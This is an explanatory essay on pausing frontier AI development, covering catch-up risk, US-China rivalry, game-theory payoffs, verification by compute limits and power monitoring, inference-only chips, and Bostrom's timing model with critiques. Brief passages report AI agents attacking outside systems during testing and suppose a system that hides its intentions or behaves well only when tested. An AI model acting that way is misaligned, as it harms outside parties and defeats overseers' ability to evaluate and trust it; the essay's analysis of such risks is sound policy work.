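A short pause would leave little to catch up on. If the computing power of clusters multiplies by 2.5 each year, it would grow by only about 25% during the 90-day maximum in Amodei's proposal, and by about 60% during the six months the 2023 letter called for. Companies often make bigger jumps than that between one model and the next.

An open-ended prohibition on superintelligence would cause no jump as long as it held, because nobody would be allowed to use the extra chips to build one. But progress could jump if the prohibition failed after many years. Ten years of cheaper chips alone would give developers around 14 to 16 times as much computing power for the same money, and they would probably have much more if they had kept buying chips for other purposes.

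The worry is most serious if a pause lasts several years and stops only the largest training runs, while companies keep buying chips and researchers keep looking for better methods. It becomes worse if AI was already close to dangerous when the pause began, because the first models trained afterwards could pass the dangerous level before anyone had studied slightly weaker models. The pause could do the most damage if it collapsed during an international crisis, when developers would have a large stock of unused computing power and a strong reason to use it quickly.

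## Would a pause hand the lead to rivals?

People who oppose a pause often object that rivals would keep going. They may mean that a unilateral pause, by one company or country, would put less careful developers in front. They may also mean that rival states will never agree to a coordinated pause, or that a state could sign and then cheat. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. Chip smuggling, for example, suggests cheating is possible, but it doesn't show that China would refuse to sign.

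### Why critics argue against pausing alone

Most well-known proposals, including the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, would bind everyone. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* uses "pause" to mean an international ban. The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause, Semafor reports.

Critics of a pause often respond as if one country would stop alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which replied to the 2025 statement by warning that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The Institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced over $53 billion in investments toward superintelligence.

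This reply doesn't address what the statement called for, but there are still good reasons to consider a unilateral pause. A government can bind only the companies it controls, so a realistic pause might leave some countries out, as Belrose expected. Some supporters would also accept starting alone. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) calls for an international moratorium but reports that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts. In the CBS News poll, though, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so support for pausing alone may depend on how the question is worded.

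### How long would the American lead last?

Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, according to a 2026 Epoch AI estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project puts the gap at four to eight months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

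The lead in chips is probably larger. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley who supports a pause, told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. He gave no figures, but a 2025 study of known AI supercomputers found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The study covered only a small part of the world's total. More chips would help American companies recover the lead after a pause, but wouldn't keep their models ahead while the companies weren't allowed to train new ones.

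Chinese companies advance partly by training models on the answers of American models (distillation) and by using methods that American researchers discovered. During a US pause, they would have less to learn this way as the gap closed, so their progress would slow. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China would need about a year to close a seven-month lead, rather than the seven months it would take at its usual speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* also includes this slowdown in its model.

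A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the gap has been steady and a share *d* of China's progress comes from American work. If this part shrinks in proportion to the gap, and the rest of China's progress continues as before, then:

time to catch up = (lead ÷ *d*) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *d*))

| Share of China's progress that comes from American work | 4-month lead lasts | 7-month lead lasts | 8-month lead lasts |
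|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| 70% | 7 months | 12 months | 14 months |

The estimate of a year thus fits a seven-month lead if China owes about 70% of its progress to American work, but nobody knows the true share. The United States would also want to resume before its lead was gone. If the share is 70%, it would have to resume after about five months to stay three months ahead.

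A unilateral pause could therefore last the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, and perhaps the six months in the 2023 letter, without handing the lead to rivals, but not the several years that some safety research may need. A single company would have even less time if its American competitors did not pause. Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits that all companies would accept together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

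Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. If China got too close during a slowdown, American companies could speed up again.

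### Would the new leader be less careful?

Losing the lead would make a catastrophe more likely only if the new leader took bigger risks. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failed, while the best American company got a C+. But the index depends heavily on what companies publish about their safety work, and publishing it is less common in China. Also, the AI agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 were American.

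Some people fear Chinese dominance even if the technology is safe. Someone who worries mainly about this will accept more risk of an accident to stay ahead.

If a pause used up the whole lead, both countries might also cut corners on safety afterward to get ahead of each other. This is one reason to save a unilateral pause for when safety researchers need it most, as supporters of the surgical pause suggest.

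### When does racing stop being the best choice?

Critics often argue that a coordinated pause is impossible because each state would do better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues tested this argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Their model has two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it does win, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system. A state that wins after pausing always keeps control. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing while the rival stays in control is worth less, and in the harshest version of the game it is worth nothing. Losing control costs both states the same amount, C, whoever built the system. In the harshest version, a state's expected payoff is:

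*p* × (*s* − (1 − *s*) × C) − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × C

Here *p* is the state's chance of winning, *s* is its chance of keeping control if it wins, and *r* is its rival's chance of keeping control if the rival wins. Both *s* and *r* are 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally strong states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 82% chance.

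| What the two states do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 5 | Payoff if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

If C is 1, critics are right. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would get more if both paused.

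When C is 5, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Either outcome can last, so the two states need a way to convince each other that they have paused. When C is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races. The best choice changes when C is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9.

When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C is above 1.4, the Frontrunner does better to pause even if the Laggard races, because it would still win 62% of the time and would avoid adding to the danger. But the Laggard would keep racing until C reached 3.6. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner's pause does encourage the Laggard to catch up, as critics fear, but pausing is still the Frontrunner's best choice.

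### How much depends on the numbers?

The inputs to the model matter a great deal, as recalculating the two turning points shows.

| Assumption, with equally strong states | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| As in the payoff table | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Losing safely is worth half as much as winning | C above 0.3 | C above 3.9 |
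| A state that pauses and wins still has a 5% chance of losing control | C above 2.7 | C above 13.8 |
| Racing is just as fast, but the risk is 5% | C above 6.8 | C above 32 |

The probability of disaster makes the biggest difference. Roussel and colleagues put it at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Two governments that trusted each other completely might still race if they thought the danger was small. Persuading officials that the risk is real may therefore help bring about an agreement as much as better inspections would.

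The model also assumes that a mutual pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe when one of the states later builds it. Someone who doubts that safety researchers would use the time well should expect a pause to help less than the model implies.

Another simplification is that each state chooses only once. In reality, a government that caught its rival racing could end its own pause, so it would lose less by trusting the rival than the table shows. Other simplifications may make a pause look easier than it is. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that more competitors would probably make agreement harder and that leaders also care about winning the next election.

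The paper argues that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is growing, and cites open letters, polls and the new AI safety institutes. But the Trump administration's opposition to global AI rules counts against this, because governments would have to sign the agreement. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement. It refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, but it cannot show how leaders in Washington and Beijing weigh the risks.

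### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". The talks were to begin by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

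On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not make clear whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He also said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips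 to China. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither the United States nor China has promised to slow down. China has responded to calls for a slowdown by asking for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China risks little by making these proposals while the United States rejects global rules, so they don't show what Xi would do if Trump offered a real pause. He might welcome a pause because it would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, or refuse because it would stop China from catching up.

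American chip controls make an agreement harder by giving Beijing a reason to suspect that any pause is another attempt to hold China back. But the controls also help, because they leave China with fewer chips that it could use to break an agreement.

Scher and colleagues recognised in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and show each side what the other is doing, then adding stricter ones. The September agreement fits the start of such a plan, although neither government has described it that way. A serious attack by AI agents could prompt faster action, as the July break-ins did in the US Senate.

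### How inspectors could check an agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement meant to last for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council, which other states could join. The agreement would limit training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
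- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train models freely.

The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

To help inspectors locate chips, governments would follow sales records, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual electricity use and protect whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take around two years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would not be very useful at first.

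Inspectors would then check what the monitored chips were doing, starting with physical access to the facilities because built-in monitoring is not ready. Chips training a model together usually work in a regular rhythm, which shows up in their power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can find this rhythm even when someone hides the training among ordinary work for customers. Over a long training run, the method caught most attempts at concealment within a day. Cheats could make the method less effective by varying how much work the chips did in each step.

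If governments had to stop AI development without preparation, the AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to take the cruder step of shutting down most of its AI chips for a while. It recommends developing in advance devices to monitor data-centre networks and ways to modify existing chips so that they can run models but not train them.

### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause lasting about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. As the new chips replaced the old ones, customers could keep using AI while developers lost the equipment they need to build stronger systems.

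Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who helped write the proposal, told Nautilus that the proposed chips would restrict certain operations that are needed to train a model but not to run one. Some designs would build an approved model permanently into the chip. Such chips already exist, but they don't sell well because companies often replace their models. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by some of the researchers, argues that chips with built-in models would become more attractive if models stopped changing.

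The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and it buys their mirrors from one German supplier, Zeiss. China has tried to build its own supply chain, but Fithian said it still needs some foreign parts.

Governments would still have to watch the old chips until they were gone. Krueger, who also helped write the proposal, reports that the team's own analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of these chips. Holliday and Fithian acknowledge that the verification tools are unfinished. Their plan assumes that China and the United States both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has stopped.

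The proposal for inference-only chips would do much more to prevent large training runs than to prevent new ideas. Researchers could still run existing models on these chips to look for better methods, although they would need other chips to test many of those methods.

### Could a country train a model in secret?

Frontier training runs are now so large that they are hard to hide. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chips amount to 20 million H100-equivalents, so if governments missed 0.1% of them, about 20,000 would be unaccounted for. Even if one country held all of those, it would need about 20 to 30 months to match OpenAI's run, and probably longer, because OpenAI's chips were likely faster than H100s.

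Better methods could change this. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years of research, the missing chips could train a model as good as Astra in two or three months. After two and a half years, a single chip could do the work of sixteen chips today.

Progress might be slower if nobody could run large experiments. One estimate is that methods double in efficiency every 13 months when compute stays low. At that rate, it would take more than four years before one chip could do what sixteen do now. That would give an agreement more time, but any fixed limit on compute would eventually stop being enough.

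The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into more powerful AI. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need compute to test their ideas, which gives inspectors something to look for. It also suggests banning research that would make inspections harder, such as ways to train one model across many distant computers.

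Research is much harder to check than a data centre. Two people can discuss an idea without leaving a trace, and a government could hide a small team from inspectors more easily than a building full of chips. Strict rules could also make honest safety researchers afraid to publish, because a result that improves safety may also improve performance.

### Smuggling, relocation and secret state projects

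American export controls show how easily chips can be smuggled when rules are weak. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. That would buy about 32,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, which is more than the 0.1% of chips that the hardwired plan allows for. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

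These cases don't prove that tracking would fail. Export controls restrict sales but don't require anyone to check where the chips go afterwards, while a pause would involve tracking them from the factory. Investigators also reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records, but only months or years later, which would be too late if someone needed only a few months to train a dangerous model.

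A company could also move to a country that had not signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. They propose denying chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. This would work better against a country with no chip industry than against one that already had large data centres.

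Governments may want exceptions to a pause for themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. If a pause had the same exception, governments could keep developing these systems in secret, with fewer outsiders able to check their safety. The promise Bessent described in Shenzhen wouldn't prevent this, because it concerns what AI may do in military operations and does not limit its development.

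The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built a huge secret programme to make them. This is a reason for caution about a pause, because it shows that a government may break a promise it publicly supports and that other countries can fail to prove it for years. The treaty had no inspections, though, and laboratories are easier to hide than data centres.

### What happens when inspectors find cheating?

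Inspections are useful only if other countries have time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Arms control experts call this the breakout time, and *AI breakout time* proposes designing an AI pause around the same idea.

Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits in its nuclear deal. But the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. An agreement can therefore fail even if verification works, because a new government may no longer want it.

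Cheaper monitoring would help an AI agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* models an agreement between two countries that can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Matched safety research that both sides can verify would keep the modelled agreement workable until about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about month 32. These dates depend on uncertain assumptions, but the result suggests governments should develop cheaper monitoring tools before they sign.

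If a country cheated on the agreement, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but they would also allow members to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Disrupting a project in China or the United States could lead to war between nuclear powers, and if other countries were too afraid to act, the threat would not deter anyone.

Force can also make the original problem worse. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack led Iraq to start a more determined programme in secret. A country that lost its data centres might likewise hide the next ones and stop cooperating with inspectors.

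Countries would still have to decide how much equipment to leave in place. The draft agreement keeps existing chips so that people can go on using AI, but a country that left could quickly start training on them. If all countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other countries would have far more time to respond, but everyone would lose most AI services. Inference-only chips are meant to preserve those services without leaving a country able to resume training within months.

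## How long a delay is worth its cost, and how would it end?

Even if every country kept to a pause, people would keep dying of diseases that a more powerful AI might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, or 15 million in 90 days and 62 million in a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much danger from AI the people now alive should accept for a chance to escape such deaths. He compares building superintelligence to surgery that could kill a patient who will certainly die of a heart condition without it.

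### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, so life expectancy rises to roughly 1,400 years.

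With a risk *x* of failure, launching gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 years when:

*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

A launch that would kill everyone 19 times out of 20 would therefore still raise life expectancy, from 40 years to 70.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that people value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years only about 33, so the limit drops to 44%. It rises to 72% if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now.

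### How long to wait for safer AI

Humanity could also wait while safety researchers reduce the risk, and launch later. To find the best time, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). By then a share e^(−*m*₀*t*) of today's people are still alive. Their expected remaining years of life are:

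E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait, and the second counts the years after a successful launch. The total is highest where its slope is zero, which gives the best wait:

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the figure in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

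Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by 1% of its level each year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so on average waiting loses more lives than it saves. If the risk instead falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting removes about five percentage points and saves far more lives than it loses. Each later year removes less because less risk remains, and after about nine and a half years, further waiting loses more lives than it saves.

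| Yearly rate at which risk falls, starting from 50% | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 700 years |
| 3% | 4.1 years | 44% | 709 years |
| 10% | 9.5 years | 19% | 899 years |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 5% | 1,190 years |

The table of best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives nearly the same answers. Its rates are the share of the risk that disappears over a full year, while the rates above apply continuously to whatever risk remains. The difference hardly matters at 10%, where Bostrom's best delay is 9.4 years. At 50%, his risk halves every year while the continuous version falls by only 39%, so his best delay is 3.9 years instead of 4.8. At 1%, launching immediately is best under both methods.

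| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 58 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

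Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait while safety barely improves. When it is very fast, researchers remove most of the danger within a year or two, so a longer wait would add little safety. Long waits make sense when progress falls between these extremes, especially if the starting risk is very high.

### What the constant death rate leaves out

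Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people are young enough to be unlikely to die soon. Using that rate in the formula raises the best wait in the 10% example from nine and a half years to about 20. The true answer would be slightly lower, since people now alive would age during the wait. Some waiting would be worthwhile even if the risk fell by only 1% a year.

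The choice of death rate can decide whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 10% and governments are considering a five-year pause. At 2.5% a year, nearly 12% of people would die before it ended, so the pause would do more harm than good even if it removed the danger completely. At the real death rate, about 4% would die, and the pause would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below about 7%. A 90-day pause would have to lower the risk by only about 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile.

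These figures assume that the pause delays superintelligence by its full length. If developers caught up quickly afterwards, fewer people would die because of the delay, though catching up quickly might itself be dangerous.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait 13 years, while someone with ten should want to wait less than a month. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would usually choose a shorter delay.

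Progress in ordinary medicine would make a long delay less deadly. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face by waiting ten. Anyone who wants a long pause therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing.

### Hurry first, pause at the end

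Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after developers have built the dangerous system, when they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk is 50% to begin with, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and starts when the system is ready.

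If people could also choose how soon to build the system, the best plan in the model would be to build it quickly and then pause before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When building it would normally take ten years and the risk starts at 50%, that means building it right away, pausing for 1.3 years and launching 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

Bostrom's advice follows from rates he chose for illustration. There is less reason to hurry if researchers can make good progress on the models they already have, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Bostrom's model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems while the company was still testing the agents, so a finished system can do harm during the pause he recommends. The system's owner would also have to hold back a hugely valuable product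 while competitors were only months behind.

In a more complicated version, researchers test the system as they make it safer. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. People launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. In the scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing would help less if the system recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

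### Pausing too early

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The first is that the pause comes too early. If it seems to achieve nothing, people conclude that it was pointless and are less willing to pause later, when a pause would have been useful.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a late pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and an early one by half a point. If the early pause used up enough public patience to make the late one ten percentage points less likely, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 5, or half a point, which would cancel the gain. If it made the late pause even less likely than that, the early pause would backfire, leaving people in more danger than if it had never happened.

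But an early pause could also make a later one easier, because governments would already have trained inspectors, located the chips and found the loopholes. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so we don't know whether an early pause would make a later one easier or harder overall.

The objection was stronger in 2023, when researchers had much weaker models to learn from. It is still hard to tell whether a given moment is too early, because that depends on how soon more dangerous systems will arrive.

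Other items on the list concern rivals, secret military projects and unused computing power, which raise separate questions. A few are about the pause itself:

- Companies may spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing to reduce the real risks.
- A pause may cause a recession, after which people compete more bitterly for what is left.
- The world stays exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI, some of which a better system could have helped prevent.

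The last of these could make a pause backfire directly, but only if the better system is safe. The recession is the least certain, because people could still use existing AI and most of the economy does not depend on stronger models. But much of the investment in new data centres does depend on them, so a sudden stop could hurt the economy.

Bostrom also allows that a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for example if governments gave more money to safety research as a compromise.

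### Future people and consent

All these calculations count only people alive today. In 2003 Bostrom did a similar calculation that included everyone who might ever live, and concluded that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point could justify delaying technology for more than ten million years. Changing who is counted can produce such different answers even if his view of AI's dangers stayed the same. He says he left future generations for later work and that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

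Even a little concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the people now alive do best by waiting nine and a half years and then accepting a 19% chance of extinction. Waiting 20 years would reduce their life expectancy by a tenth, from 899 years to 807, but would lower the chance of extinction at launch to 7%. Someone who would give up a tenth of a very long life to make a human future much more likely should wait at least 20 years.

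The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Philosophers often study one view at a time, and Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle. But Häggström has reason to worry about how people will use the paper, because a politician may remember the surgery analogy without the restriction.

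Häggström also objects that the model ignores what existing people want. Most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and argues that love for children and love for elderly parents roughly cancel out. This argument leaves out people who care what happens after everyone now alive has died.

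Häggström is particularly shocked that immediate launch is sometimes best even at a 95% risk. In the basic model this happens only if waiting brings no safety progress at all. People must then choose between a 5% chance of a very long life and the certainty of an ordinary one, and many would still choose the ordinary one.

Häggström's main complaint is that nobody has asked the people whose lives would be at risk. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, but a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's life without it. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution today could hold a vote to establish that. People who would die during a pause have not agreed to the delay either, but the survivors could still decide to launch,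 while extinction would be irreversible.

Another objection is that the simple sum treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97 people out of 100 so that the other three could each live 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would think it right. A 97% chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

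When a reader put this to him, Bostrom replied that the simple sum shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance. This reply deals with the 97%, but the risks in his more careful models are still large. One model accounts for people's impatience, better lives after the launch and the smaller value of each extra year in a very long life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in that model is after 8.4 years, when the risk is still 21%.

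The surgery comparison also leaves out outcomes worse than death. If a failed launch could put people under the permanent control of a cruel ruler or machine, they should accept less risk than the model implies.

### Would a temporary pause become permanent?

Bostrom fears that a brief pause might become a permanent ban. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later helped found a company that aims to automate work, argued this at length in the 2023 debate about a pause. He is not the Barnett who studied how much compute researchers need to find new methods. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

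Barnett expected a temporary pause to continue by default, because companies would have to show that a new system was safe before governments lifted the pause. Many people who worry about AI think a dangerous system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If so, no company could prove its system safe in six months, and perhaps not for decades. Other groups might want to keep the pause for different reasons, such as protecting jobs. In 2011 the German government shut the country's oldest nuclear reactors for what it said would be three months, and they never reopened.

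Another reason is procrastination, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a little later. The old and the ill would gain most from an early launch, but the people who control it may always be healthy enough to prefer another few years of safety work. Competition usually prevents this kind of delay, so he worries about it most when a single powerful body decides.

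A pause could instead end too soon. AI companies earn huge revenues, investors have paid for data centres, and both would press governments to lift any restriction. A new government could also abandon the pause, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal. Barnett sees a substantial chance that a pause would become permanent, but he based this forecast on his own judgement and a few comparisons.

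How a pause begins may affect how it ends. Bostrom thinks officials are less likely to keep a pause too long if they adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement has turned people against the idea of superintelligence. A leading company that pauses alone runs almost no risk of stopping forever, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. The possibility that a mass movement could prolong a pause gives campaigners a reason to say what would make them support a restart.

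### Would a long pause need oppressive control?

Barnett's second argument is that governments could maintain an indefinite pause only by creating something close to a global police state. Advanced AI might make a country richer than the rest of the world combined, so any country would have a strong reason to violate the pause. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though the temptation there is much smaller.

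Enforcement would also become harder every year as chips got cheaper. Even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, they would return to their old price within about a decade. Barnett estimated from the computing power of the human brain that developers might eventually be able to train a human-level system with 10^24 operations, an amount of computing that cost around $1 million in 2023. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also sets its ceiling at 10^24 operations. Better methods come largely from small experiments and published ideas, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to police what researchers write and say.

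He admitted that the conclusion was uncertain, and that he would prefer even a police state to a catastrophe that was clearly about to happen. But he thought the evidence for catastrophe was too weak to justify a police state, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human values well. That reason is less convincing now, because in later experiments its successor gave disturbing answers after a little bad training.

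Katja Grace had replied to this kind of argument the year before, in an essay about slowing down AI. She pointed out that ordinary laws, professional rules and public distaste hold the world back from many valuable technologies. Scientists do not clone people, for example, and stopping them did not require a world government. For decades, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against a kind of streptococcus that kills about 500,000 people a year. She concluded that deliberately slowing a technology is common and does not require extreme measures.

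Her examples are good evidence against the claim that restraint always needs oppressive control. They also support Barnett's other claim, because several of these restrictions lasted a very long time, and the vaccine case shows how much harm a long restriction can do. Cloning is an imperfect comparison, since allowing it would not make a country rich or powerful.

The disagreement about control is partly about how long a pause would last. For the first several years, inspectors could watch large data centres and chip factories, much as they watch nuclear material, without reading anyone's private messages. If the pause lasted until a few cheap chips were enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors would have to watch far more people, and more intrusively, unless safety research had made such systems less dangerous by then.

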